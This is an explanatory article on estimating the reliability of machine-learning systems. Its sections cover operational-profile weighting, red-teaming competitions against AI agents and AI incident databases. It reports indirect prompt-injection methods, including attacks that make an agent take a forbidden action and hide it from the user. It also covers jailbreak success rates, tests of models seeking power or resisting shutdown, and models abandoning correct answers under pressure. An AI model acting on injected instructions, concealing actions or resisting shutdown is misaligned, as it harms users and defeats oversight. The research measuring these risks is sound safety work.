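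According to NIST, the factor between 25°C and 125°C is 133 if E is 0.5 electronvolts and 17,597 if E is 1.0. A component that lasted 500 hours in the oven would last about 7.6 years at room temperature in the first case and about 1,000 years in the second. Engineers therefore need a good estimate of E, which they can get by testing at several temperatures. LED makers routinely run such tests because LEDs can last more than 60,000 hours, or almost seven years. *Gamma Process Degradation Modeling and Performance-Driven Opportunistic Maintenance Optimization* (2026) points out that the factor alone gives no margin of error.

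Escobar and Meeker (2006), in *A Review of Accelerated Test Models*, distinguish this kind of test from the "elephant test", which puts a product under harsh conditions to expose design flaws. They consider it very risky to use an elephant test to predict how a product will perform in normal use. In one case they cite, engineers spent heavily to remove a failure that would never have happened in service.

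Adversarial attacks are closer to elephant tests, which apply severe stress to expose failures but don't give a failure rate for ordinary use. Zheng and colleagues describe attacks as a form of acceleration and give the Arrhenius equation for heat, but no equivalent equation for attacks.

One simple way to accelerate a test, running the product more often than in ordinary use, does work for software. Escobar and Meeker describe a washing-machine bearing that lasts 12 years at 8 loads a week and would last about 10 months at 112 loads a week, provided each load causes the same wear. A classifier that will see 1,000 pictures a day in service could process a year's worth in a few minutes. Its error rate needs no conversion if the pictures are a fair sample of those it will process in service. But somebody has to supply the correct labels, and many are needed when errors are rare.

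### Why attacks have no acceleration factor

The reaction that destroys a component in an oven test also happens at room temperature, but more slowly. An attacker, by contrast, searches for a harmful input, which might never turn up in ordinary use.

A simplified classifier shows how much an attacker's search matters. Suppose its decision depends on a weighted sum of the 3,072 colour values in a small picture, with every weight of size w. An attacker who moves each value by ε in the harmful direction changes the sum by 3,072εw. Random noise that moves each value by ε in either direction typically changes it by √3,072 × εw, or about 55εw, because most of the changes cancel out. The attack therefore changes the sum about 55 times as much as noise of the same size. If a few large weights dominated the sum, the ratio would be much smaller, so no single constant could convert attack results into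 error rates under noise.

A classifier that resists attacks better can make more errors on ordinary inputs. In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) trained one CIFAR-10 classifier normally and another on images attacked with PGD. The second was much more robust to small changes, but its error rate on unaltered test pictures was 16.3%, compared with 8.5% for the first. Estimating ordinary error rates by scaling down the attack results by a fixed factor would therefore have favored the wrong classifier for ordinary pictures.

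### Weighting failures by how often each input occurs

Analysts can still combine laboratory results with information about use. In a hypothetical example, a laboratory measures how often a camera misreads clean, creased and torn address labels on parcels, and the depot counts how often each kind arrives.

| Label | Share of parcels | Probability of a misreading | Contribution to the overall rate |
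|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.0009 |
| Creased | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.0018 |
| Torn | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.0050 |
| All | 1.00 | | 0.0077 |

The camera misreads 0.77% of parcels. A plain average of the three probabilities would be about 17%, more than 20 times too high, because it treats torn labels as if they were as common as clean ones.

Parcels with torn labels are the smallest group, at 1% of the total, but they cause 65% of the misreadings, so the estimated failure rate depends heavily on their share. In the next table, each change in this share is offset by an equal and opposite change in the share of parcels with clean labels.

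| Share of torn labels | Overall rate of misreading |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.32% |
| 1% | 0.77% |
| 2% | 1.27% |
| 5% | 2.77% |

Small weights are also the hardest to estimate. If the depot inspects 200 parcels and finds two torn labels, the 95% interval for their share runs from 0.12% to 3.6%, so the overall rate could be between 0.33% and 2.1%. If the true share is 1%, there is a 13% chance that the 200 parcels would include no torn labels. The depot would then estimate an overall rate of about 0.27%, about a third of the true rate. To estimate the share of torn labels to within 20% of its true value, it would have to inspect about 9,500 parcels.

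### Dividing the inputs into cells

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers*, apply this weighting to machine-learning classifiers. The first author is Xingyu Zhao, who also led the work on conservative Bayesian inference for road tests. The method divides all possible inputs into m small cells and estimates the probability that the classifier will mislabel the next input:

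λ = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₘpₘ

Here wᵢ is the probability that the next input falls in cell i, and pᵢ is the probability that the classifier mislabels a random input from that cell. Together, the wᵢ form the operational profile.

Each cell has to be small enough that everything in it has the same correct label. This is often possible because pictures of different things are well separated in the image collections that researchers have checked. A cell can usually be several times wider than the changes attackers make without including two kinds of object.

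Zhao and colleagues estimate the weights with kernel density estimation, which replaces each recorded input with a small hill of probability and adds up the hills. A cell near many recorded inputs gets a high weight. They estimate pᵢ by drawing random inputs from the cell and calculating the share that the classifier mislabels. An attack would only look for one mislabeled input. If one input in a million within a cell causes a mistake, a good attack may find it every time, but pᵢ is still 0.000001.

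Tests of the method used three artificial sets of points in a square and two image datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10.

| Data | Error on test set | Unweighted average of cells | Weighted estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points, main example | 1.80% | 0.30% | 0.49% |
| Points, sparse | 8.00% | 0.80% | 0.83% |
| Points, dense | 0.79% | 0.47% | 0.52% |
| MNIST | 2.35% | 10.7% | 3.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.53% | 23.8% | 23.4% |

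In the main example, the classifier makes most of its mistakes near the middle of the square, where most of the points are, so weighting raises the estimate from 0.30% to 0.49%. For MNIST, weighting cuts the estimate by about two thirds because the classifier did better in the more common cells. Weighting makes little difference for CIFAR-10 because its estimated profile is nearly flat.

The estimates for the points are probably too low. If the test points and future inputs come from the same distribution, the test error already estimates λ, so the weighted estimate should be close to it. In the sparse set, the weighted estimate is only a tenth of the test error. The most likely cause is how the method treats cells with no recorded points. Nobody knows the correct label there, so Zhao and colleagues use the label the classifier gives most often. If the classifier is wrong throughout an empty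 cell, the method counts no failures in it. They acknowledge that treating this label as correct is a strong assumption where a classifier performs very badly in some region.

The published error bars are also doubtful. For the main example, the paper gives a variance of 0.000004 and a 97.5% upper bound of 0.4899%. The paper's own formula adds 1.96 times the square root of the variance to the estimate, which gives an upper bound of 0.88%. Either the listed variance is a standard error, or the published bound is much too low.

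### Too many cells to test

The main example has 62,500 cells, but a CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 colour values, and splitting each value's range in two would produce more than 10^924 cells. Zhao and colleagues therefore used a neural network to compress each picture to 16 numbers, and evaluated the 23,000 most probable cells in this compressed space. At 6.74 seconds per cell, that takes about 43 hours on a single machine.

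Evaluating only the most common cells leaves out rare ones like the torn labels. Zhao and colleagues suggest assuming that the system always fails in untested cells. If the tested cells cover 99% of use, this assumption adds one percentage point to λ, more than the camera's failure rate in the parcel example.

Dong and colleagues instead draw a random sample of cells and average their failure probabilities, weighted by the profile. They used this version on the two CIFAR-10 classifiers above and found a lower λ for the one trained on attacked images, even though it made almost twice as many errors on the test set. This result depends on what counts as an ordinary input. They let each colour value in a CIFAR-10 cell vary by a tenth of its full range and assume that all combinations of changes within the cell are equally likely. That describes a very noisy camera better than a change in the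 light, which would brighten neighbouring pixels together. With a good camera, the normally trained classifier could easily be more reliable.

The same trade-off appeared on a real robot, a small wheeled vehicle that Dong and colleagues trained to recognise five kinds of traffic sign. Training on attacked images lowered its average precision, a measure of detection accuracy, from 0.98 to about 0.81. They warn that such a large loss can outweigh the gain in robustness and make the system less reliable.

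The weights in these image experiments aren't an operational profile in the usual sense either. CIFAR-10 contains 6,000 pictures of each kind of object, but no product will receive pictures of frogs and lorries equally often. Both papers acknowledge that developers tend to collect balanced training data, which may not match later use. A company could fix this by taking the weights from a log of real inputs, which wouldn't need labels because the weights depend only on which inputs arrive.

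### Operational profiles for language models

*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) extends the weighting to language models. It replaces the cells with kinds of task, such as coding in Python or in C++, and weights each by how often people ask for it. Published figures on chatbot use, such as OpenAI's for ChatGPT, could supply the weights. The analyst enters a range of prior beliefs instead of a single one and gets a range of failure rates.

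The method also gives the probability of completing a series of tasks without failure, which is closer to what a user needs. For the parcel camera, the probability of reading all 100 labels in a series correctly is (1 − 0.0077)^100, or 46%. This calculation requires the tasks to be independent, so Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues limit their method to models that start each task in a new session. They say an agent whose memory or tools carry results from one task to the next would need a different kind of model.

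Kinds of task are much easier to count than cells, but much broader. If a benchmark's Python questions are easier than the ones programmers ask, the measured failure rate for Python will be too low, and giving Python the correct weight won't fix that.

### Changes that a person would tolerate

Another approach is to specify which changes to an image a machine should cope with, which doesn't require estimating a profile. Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, require a vision system to perform as well on altered images as on the originals, as long as the alteration doesn't affect people's performance.

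To find that limit, they showed images to about 2,000 people online for a fifth of a second each and asked whether each one contained a car. They altered the images in eight ways, including blur, frost and changes in brightness. They scored each alteration with an existing formula for image quality, in which 0 means no visible loss of quality and scores rise towards 1 as quality falls. The limit for each alteration is roughly the score at which people's accuracy became significantly worse. For photographs from the ImageNet collection, the limit was 0.98 for blur, 0.84 for frost and 0.48 for shifts in colour.

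Hu and colleagues require that, for image changes within the human limit, a system's accuracy must not fall and its answers must stay as consistent as they are under very slight changes. The second requirement needs no correct labels, so a company could check it on pictures from its own cameras.

None of the 13 image classifiers tested met the requirements with 95% confidence. Accuracy on noisy images fell by up to 8 percentage points for the classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, but mostly by half a point or less for those trained on ImageNet. For ResNet50, a widely used classifier in the second group, failing reflects the strictness of the test more than the quality of the classifier. It was right on 99.53% of the original images and 99.08% of the noisy ones, a difference of 0.45 points with a standard deviation of 0.61. To pass with that much uncertainty, it would have had to score a full point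 higher on noisy images than on the originals, which was impossible because it was already above 99.5% on the originals.

The method found weaknesses that an existing benchmark had missed. One classifier ranked first of seven on the benchmark's compressed images but fifth when the test covered the full range of compression that people tolerate.

A human limit also excludes pictures that nobody could have recognised, which were among the inputs to the attacked CIFAR-10 classifier. But the limits apply only to the task and images in the experiment. For frost, the limit was 0.84 on ImageNet photographs and 0.61 on the blurrier CIFAR-10 pictures. People would probably tolerate more distortion if they had longer than a fifth of a second to look.

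Hu and colleagues drew the settings of each alteration uniformly from a range, so meeting the requirements doesn't give a failure rate. They note that heavy snow matters less for a car in the tropics. To get a failure rate, an engineer would have to measure how often each level of frost or blur occurs and weight the results accordingly. ResNet50 mislabelled 0.43% of clear images and 0.93% of frosted ones. If 5% of a camera's pictures had frost with the same mix of severities and the rest were clear, the overall error rate would be about 0.46%. If half had frost, it would be 0.68%.

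### When somebody chooses the inputs

All these weights describe inputs that arrive without regard to the system's weaknesses. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues similarly say that analysts can study reliability in a benign setting but must consider a malicious actor when they study security.

If a share a of the inputs comes from attackers who succeed with probability s, the failure rate becomes

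λ = (1 − a) × (w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₘpₘ) + a × s

As with the email agent in the first section, an attack test measures only s. Neither a nor s stays fixed.

Suppose some customers of the parcel company discover that they can claim compensation for lost parcels if they tear the labels. If these customers send 1% of all parcels, the misreading rate rises from 0.77% to 1.26%. The company then improves the camera until it misreads only 1% of torn labels. The rate for honest customers falls to 0.28%, and tearing a label rarely leads to compensation.

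Suppose the cheats find a printed pattern that the camera always misreads. The overall rate returns to 1.28%, even though the camera reads torn labels far better than before and reads other labels no worse. The pattern had a weight of zero in the depot's records because nobody had a reason to print it before. If word spreads and 5% of parcels carry it, the rate rises to 5.3%. Even a complete log of past parcels wouldn't have given the right weight, because the number of people who use the pattern depends on how well it works.

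The company can still calculate how common cheating would have to be for deliberate failures to outnumber ordinary ones. If the pattern always works, this happens once more than about one parcel in 360 carries it. The company has to check real parcels to find out whether that many do.

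## Attack records for language models and AI agents

As with the parcel camera, attack tests on an email or shopping agent estimate how often attacks succeed, but not how many attacks the agent will face. Much of the public evidence on success rates for language models comes from competitions that pay people to make agents misbehave.

### A month of paid attacks

In a competition held from 8 March to 6 April 2025, almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to break agents built on 22 language models, according to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025). Gray Swan, an AI security company, ran the competition with the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were among the sponsors, and prizes totaled $171,800.

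The organisers wrote 44 simulated jobs. In one, the agent was a medical clerk with access to the records of 100 patients and a rule against discussing any patient except the current user. The attacker tried to get another patient's records. Other goals were to make an agent pursue a forbidden aim, produce forbidden content or take a forbidden action. Attackers either talked to the agent directly or used indirect prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material the agent would read, such as a log file. The interface concealed which model each agent used.

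An attack counted as a success if the agent's behaviour met the written criteria for that job. Programs checked whether the agent had made the forbidden tool call. If a program couldn't determine this, three language models voted. Participants could appeal against a rejection, first to a stronger model and then to a person at UK AISI.

Gray Swan (2025) published the counts for every model. These are some of them.

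| Model | Chats | Successful attacks | Success rate per chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 110,089 | 1,613 | 1.47% |
| GPT-4o | 100,109 | 2,415 | 2.41% |
| o3 | 13,958 | 349 | 2.50% |
| Grok 2 | 83,715 | 3,470 | 4.15% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 57,382 | 3,380 | 5.89% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 76,228 | 4,951 | 6.49% |
| All 22 models | 1,797,957 | 62,137 | 3.46% |

Newer models have since replaced all of these. Within this group, the more recent models weren't reliably harder to attack, and the more capable ones were only slightly harder.

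*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* also gives a much higher average success rate of 12.7%, with 5.7% for direct attacks and 27.1% for indirect ones. Both of those rates are above 3.46%, so the two sets of figures must measure different things. Results from a later competition suggest what the difference is.

### The follow-up competition

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the results of another competition Gray Swan ran in late 2025, with 464 participants, 13 newer models and $40,000 in prizes. Every attack was indirect. To succeed in most scenarios, an attack had to make the agent take the harmful action and then give the user a final answer with no sign of it, because users tend to read only that answer.

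Participants started 271,588 chats. After seeing the agent's response, they could submit the attack for judging, and they did so 67,634 times. Of these submissions, 8,648 succeeded, a success rate of 3.2% per chat and 12.8% per submission. The 12.7% from the spring competition is probably also a rate per submission.

Attack success rates per chat ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Dziemian and colleagues call these an upper bound on vulnerability to single-turn attacks. Participants could see the whole conversation and knew which action they had to trigger, while a real attacker would have to guess. The organisers had also asked developers to switch off their extra filters. But the rates aren't a strict upper bound, since a more skilled attacker could do better under the same conditions.

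The competition is now held regularly, with further rounds up to August 2026. In November, a larger contest against agents as companies deploy them was under way, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from the developer Reflection. Human attackers may be running out of new ideas, but *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that stronger automated attackers still fool models that had looked robust on public benchmarks.

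### Per attempt, per target, per attacker

Suppose each attempt on an agent succeeds with a probability of 1%, independently of the others. The chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%

Now suppose that every attack works on 1% of targets and no attack works on the rest. An attacker who picks a target at random still has a 1% chance of success, whether they make one attempt or 100. The success rate for single attempts is the same as in the earlier case, although a persistent attacker would break most targets there and only 1% here.

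Developers can separate them by reporting attack success after different numbers of attempts. Gray Swan tested Claude Opus 4.5 this way, and The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives the results. The last column of the table shows the results expected if attacks succeeded on 7.5% of attempts against 63% of targets and never succeeded against the other 37%.

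| Attempts | Measured success | If all attempts were independent | If 37% of targets never gave way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% | 34% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% | 63% |

The data resemble a mixture of the two patterns. Most targets fail if the attacker keeps trying, but a large minority resist at least 100 attempts. Three measurements can't show that those targets would resist 10,000. The same flattening could appear if later attempts were too similar to earlier ones to add much. In the same tests, competing models such as GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro did worse, with attack success rates as high as 92%. When the organisers of the spring competition replayed their best attacks on 19 models, most models failed at nearly every job within 10 attempts.

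Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a safety report published with the model in February 2026, breaks attack success rates down by environment. According to VentureBeat, no attack succeeded in 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the chance of at least one success within 200 attempts was 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards. If the attempts had been independent, that chance would have reached 78.6% by the eighth attempt.

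Those last two percentages equal 11 and 8 out of 14, so the test may have used only 14 scenarios. If so, the 95% interval for the rate without safeguards is 49% to 95%, and the measured benefit of the safeguards is a difference of three scenarios. Thousands of attempts on the same 14 scenarios provide much weaker evidence about a new scenario than about those 14.

In later cards, Anthropic describes Claude Mythos 5 as having the best result yet on an outside prompt-injection benchmark from Gray Swan. It also reports that Sonnet 5 resists injection better than Sonnet 4.6, but it based that partly on a new benchmark, so the figures aren't directly comparable with those in older cards.

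OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 has a short section on training the model to resist prompt injection. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about the problem, thinks such training makes attacks much harder, and mentions a public challenge in which 6,000 attempts failed. Under the zero-failure bound, that would put the success rate of similar attempts below 0.05%. Willison still advises against deploying an agent where an injection could do irreversible damage, because an attacker may find a better method.

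In the follow-up competition, only 0.5% of about 12,000 attempts against Opus 4.5 succeeded, yet participants broke it in 13 of 37 scenarios, or 35%. If attempts had been spread evenly and every scenario had been equally vulnerable, participants would have broken it in about 30. Uneven effort may explain part of the gap, but successes were probably concentrated in the more vulnerable scenarios here too.

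Attack success looks worst when counted by attacker. With 22 models and 44 jobs, the spring competition had 968 combinations to break, and five participants each broke 924 of them (95%). The tie suggests that 924 was the maximum score, perhaps because one model didn't count towards the ranking (21 × 44 = 924). Only 3.5% of chats succeeded, but an expert with a month to work could break nearly every combination.

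### Attacks that work on several models

Zou reports in *Current State of AI Agent Security* that between 15% and 50% of the attacks in the spring competition also worked on other models. Attacks that had succeeded against the most robust models were the most likely to work on others.

Dziemian and colleagues found the same pattern when they replayed 2,679 successful attacks on every model. The 44 attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded on other models 44% to 81% of the time. None of the attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, succeeded on Opus 4.5. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which helped with the analysis, also stresses this one-way transfer in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*.

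When one model is used to check another, attacks that transfer between them make the check less reliable. If attacks get past each model 10% of the time and the models fail independently, 1% of attacks will get past both. If half the attacks that beat one model also beat the other, 5% will. Pan and colleagues warn that agents built on the same model are especially likely to fail together.

Many attacks failed when Dziemian and colleagues repeated them on the same model they had worked against before. Model outputs are partly random, and the organisers had tested each attack only once per model, so the recorded successes include some attacks that worked by chance. Suppose participants try 1,000 attacks that each work 1% of the time and 10 that each work half the time. They will record about 15 successes, 10 of them from the weaker attacks. If they repeat those 15, on average fewer than three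 will work again.

Successful attacks also came in groups of close variants. One participant wrote a template that, with small changes, produced 63 successful attacks across 21 scenarios and nine models. Like the 13 Waymos that entered construction zones on three days, these attacks are closer to one discovery than to 63. Dziemian and colleagues give a 95% interval of 4.68% to 4.96% for the success rate of attacks on agents that use software tools. That interval is probably much too narrow, because it implies that almost every chat was counted as separate evidence.

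### Prizes, graders and missing attacks

The main ranking in the spring competition counted each combination of model and job only once, so participants had good reason to move on after a success. Claude 3.7 Sonnet without reasoning, one of the hardest models to break, received 118,905 chats, about twice as many as Llama 3.1 405B.

An attacker who moves on after breaking each job will have a lower success rate than one who makes the same number of attempts on every job. Suppose attacks succeed once in two attempts on one job and once in 200 on another. An attacker who stops after breaking each will need about 202 attempts for two successes, a rate of 1%. An attacker who makes 100 attempts on each job will succeed about 50 times in 200, a rate of 25%, against the same model.

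OpenAI's o3 joined the spring competition near the end, when participants could reuse attacks that had worked on other models. The organisers warn that this may have inflated the model's measured attack success rate.

Graders also make mistakes. One task required the agent to break a rule against writing in French. A participant had it repeat "week-end" 100 times, and the automatic grader accepted this. Another task was to make an agent knowingly overcharge for insulin. A participant told the agent that the product was ten times as concentrated, which made the price appear fair, but the attempt still passed. The appeals process couldn't correct such errors because participants had no reason to appeal a success, so it could only add successes that the graders had missed.

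Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give a formula for the effect of grading errors. If the true success rate is α, the expected measured rate is

(TPR × α) + FPR × (1 − α)

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that the grader marks as successes, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes. When the true success rate α is small, false positives can make up much of the measured rate. If α is 1%, the TPR is 95% and the FPR is 1%, the measured rate is 1.94%, almost double the true rate.

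A grader's errors can also make one model look safer than another that is equally vulnerable. Chouldechova and colleagues describe two systems against which attacks succeed half the time, and a grader that judges 80% of each system's answers correctly. The measured success rates are 46% and 60%, because most of the grader's errors on the first system are successful attacks it missed, while most of its errors on the second are failed attacks it counted as successes. They recommend that researchers check graders separately for every model, which few do.

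A developer could also update its model during a competition, so that a single attack success rate would combine results from two systems. In the follow-up competition, successes grew roughly in line with attempts for every model, which suggests that no developer made a large fix partway through, though a small one could go unnoticed. Developers are more likely to fix their models afterwards. Gray Swan shares attack data with them, so a later model may do well on old attacks because it was trained on them. A new competition would test that model more fairly than the old attacks would.

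The public sees only part of the record. Seven of the 22 models in the spring competition remained anonymous at their developers' request. Dziemian and colleagues published 95 successful attacks, all against Qwen and all chosen because they had failed on every closed model. This selection is justified because publishing attacks that work on popular products would help criminals. But it also means that any of those closed models will look almost perfectly safe when tested with the public set, which contains only attacks that had already failed on it.

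### When two success rates can't be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues mainly object that researchers compare success rates that measure different things. In one study they examine, a new attack method had a success rate of 89% against a Llama 2 model, compared with 31% for an established method. For the new method, the researchers generated 392 answers to each harmful question, had a program pick the most harmful, and counted a success if that answer was judged harmful. For the established method, they generated one answer per question. If each answer has a 1% chance of being harmful, 392 tries will produce at least one harmful answer 98% of the time, so the comparison couldn't show which method was better.

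They also asked a smaller Llama 2 model 160 harmful questions without using any attack, and collected 50 answers to each. At least one answer passed for 83% of the questions. The best of 17 published attack methods had scored 88% on the same questions, with a different grader and a similar number of tries. Much of the apparent power of these attacks may therefore come from repetition.

Some of the questions weren't harmful. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that only one of the ten questions meant to break OpenAI's rules on political activity clearly did. A model that answers such questions helpfully will look unsafe.

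*Proprietary Problems*, a Cisco report (Conley and Chang, 2026), tested leading models with single messages and with longer conversations, and the models ranked differently in the two tests.

Old results may not carry over to new models either. Published success rates for attacks on agents that operate a computer range from 13% to 98%. In *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (2026), a team tried to reproduce four of the best-known attacks on newer models, and all 40 attempts failed. This is limited evidence of progress, because zero successes in 40 are compatible with a true rate of up to 7%, and the team wrote its versions by hand, whereas an automated search had found the wording of at least one of the originals. The team concludes that wording probably matters more than the type of attack.

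Competitions partly address the critique, because every model faces the same participants, goals and graders. Dziemian and colleagues hid the models' names, and most models had between 130 and 160 attackers. The ranking stayed largely stable throughout, so it probably reflects real differences between models. According to CAISI, people who adapt to each defence represent real adversaries better than a fixed list of attacks does. The organisers agree with the critics about absolute rates, writing that because effort was uneven, their rates shouldn't be used to measure security in real deployments.

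Chouldechova and colleagues, for their part, have no objection to attacks as a way of finding weaknesses.

### Forecasting failures too rare to appear in a test

A developer may test a model on 1,000 requests and then release it to people who send billions. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict failures at that scale from tests in which none occurred.

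One study measured the probability that a request would produce a harmful answer, rather than recording whether it did. The researchers could calculate the probability of a particular sentence from the probabilities the model assigns to each word, even when the sentence was far too unlikely to observe by sampling. The overall danger depends mostly on the few requests most likely to produce harmful answers, so the researchers needed to know how quickly the highest probability rises as the number of requests grows.

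Extreme-value theory, the statistics of record highs and lows, suggests an answer. Jones and colleagues convert each probability p into a score,

ψ = −log(−log p)

and assume that, among n requests, the highest score rises in a straight line with the logarithm of n:

ψ(n) = c + d × log n

They estimate c and d from the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line.

In practice, each tenfold increase in requests shrinks the exponent of the highest failure probability by the same proportion. If the worst request in 100 has a 10^−6 probability of causing a failure, and the worst in 1,000 has a 10^−4 probability, the exponent has shrunk by a third. The forecast for the worst request is then 10^−2.67, or about 0.2%, in 10,000 requests, 1.7% in 100,000, and 6.5% in a million. A test of 1,000 requests would almost certainly show no failures, although the model would be likely to fail in service.

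To check the forecasts, the team generated 100,000 requests for information about each of 19 dangerous chemicals and biological agents. They fitted the line to between 100 and 1,000 requests and used it to predict the worst probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. Underestimates are the more dangerous error because they could lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

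The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of 50. If 72% were off by at most one power of ten, the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 on average, a factor of about 3,000. Larger tests reduced the average error, to about 1.3 powers of ten with 1,000 requests. The method relies on only ten scores, so a few unusual requests can change the line's slope.

Forecasts were more accurate on other tasks. In multiple-choice questions about whether a model would seek power or resist being shut down, the average error in the worst probability was 0.05. In an experiment on finding harmful requests, the team used forecasts to decide whether to spend a fixed budget on a cheap model or an expensive one. They chose correctly 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always making the more common choice. The forecasts in this experiment tended to be slightly too high, and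 the overestimate grew as they extended further ahead.

All these tests drew the small and large samples from the same source. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test what happens when the requests change, as they will if attackers learn what works. Their largest test sets were also far smaller than a popular model's daily traffic. The method therefore accounts for the number of requests but still needs a sample that resembles actual use, like the weighting methods in the previous section.

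### Rounds until a model contradicts itself

Some failures occur when a user keeps insisting, within a single conversation, that a model's correct answer is wrong until the model changes it. In *Time-To-Inconsistency*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025) treat the number of rounds this takes as a time to failure.

The study tested nine models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 700 questions from school to professional level. After a correct answer, the model faced up to eight follow-ups, such as misleading hints, emotional appeals and claims that experts disagreed. A conversation counted as a failure at the first wrong answer. Conversations in which the model was still correct after eight rounds are right-censored, like the agents in the first section that were still running after 100 hours.

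If h(t) is the probability of failing in round t after surviving all the earlier rounds, the probability of surviving through round t is

S(t) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(t))

In a test sample of 140 conversations, 52 lasted all eight rounds and the rest failed in round 5.7 on average. If the risk of failure were constant, it would have to be about 12% a round for 52 to last, and the average failure would come in round 3.9. The risk therefore seems to have grown as the pressure continued. A single accuracy score would not show this, and eight rounds are too few to tell whether the 52 would have failed later.

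Li and colleagues also measured how much the user's messages changed in meaning. An abrupt change from one message to the next sharply raised the risk of failure. Greater total change over the conversation appeared to lower the risk, which they interpret as a sign that models adapt. But they also report that the quarter of conversations with the most total change failed sooner, at a median of 4.2 rounds, while low-risk conversations lasted almost eight rounds.

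The protective effect may be partly an artefact. Longer conversations have more messages in which change can add up, so survival could cause a high total rather than result from it. The team's best-performing model is particularly exposed to this problem because it summarises each conversation as a whole. Their other main model is less exposed because it compares conversations at the same round, and it also shows a protective effect.

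They then turned the best-performing model into an alarm that estimates the risk of failure in the next two rounds. It went off before the failure in 76% of the conversations that failed, typically two rounds ahead, and in 19% of those that didn't fail. But 63% of the conversations failed, because every follow-up was an attempt to mislead the language model. In a service where 1% of conversations fail, about 96% of the warnings from an alarm with the same two rates would be false.

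## Databases of AI incidents and the duty to report them

Attack competitions record failures that people set out to cause. When a chatbot or hiring tool harms someone in ordinary use, the public usually learns of it from the news, if at all. Several databases collect these stories, and the best documented is the AI Incident Database. The engineer Sean McGregor started it so that developers could learn from one another's mistakes, as airlines do.

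The AI Incident Database held 878 incidents at the end of 2024. By 27 November 2026, its *Large language model developers* page listed an incident numbered 1836. The total is somewhat lower than 1836, because editors retire a number when they merge two entries, but the collection has roughly doubled in two years.

### From a news story to a numbered incident

Anyone can submit a news story, court filing or other public document to the AI Incident Database, and an editor decides whether it describes a new incident. The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system played a part. Editors consider whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI, but they don't try to establish whether every allegation is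 true.

An event counts as a near harm only if something outside the system prevented the damage. For example, it is a near harm if a worker cuts the power to a robot that is moving dangerously, but usually not if the robot detects the problem and shuts itself down. Editors also normally leave out failed benchmarks, routine outages, wrong answers that nobody relied on, and demonstrations of attacks that hurt no one.

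Later stories about the same event go under the same incident number. If a robotaxi blocks an ambulance and a regulator then investigates, the database has one incident with two reports. Repeated failures are harder to count because editors can give a whole series one number, give its parts separate numbers, or do both.

One incident number can therefore cover one failure or thousands. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists the 148 incidents added from May to July 2026. In one, an automated moderation system wrongly banned more than 8,000 Discord users. In another, Waymo robotaxis reportedly entered closed freeway construction zones in Arizona and California. By contrast, two batches of AI-generated airport videos about the same Kosovo politician, one with supporters and one with opponents, have separate numbers.

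About half of the 148 cases fall into four groups: scams, political influence operations, sexual imagery, and other misuse of people's identity or likeness. These harms are serious, but in most of these cases the AI did what its user wanted, so an engineer estimating reliability would have to set them aside.

### The 72 reliability incidents

Hong and colleagues did this sorting by hand for the 126 incidents in the database up to 9 October 2021. They judged that 72 concerned reliability, and 29 of those involved injury or death. For each incident they recorded the company, its sector, the AI system, the algorithm, the cause and whether anyone was hurt, according to Zheng and colleagues, who host the file.

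Common causes included prediction errors, biased models, poor data and adversarial attacks. Hong and colleagues leave out incidents with no known cause and show the other causes in a word cloud, with more common words in larger type. Readers can see which causes came up often but not what share each had. The labels also overlap. If a car fails to recognise an overturned lorry because its training pictures contained none, one person might label the cause a prediction error and another poor data.

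Newer projects use language models to code incidents. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Harm Taxonomy* rates the severity of every incident in the database this way, and reports that its program agrees with expert consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other. That makes it practical to code the whole collection by one set of rules, although the program can't supply causes that the news stories left out.

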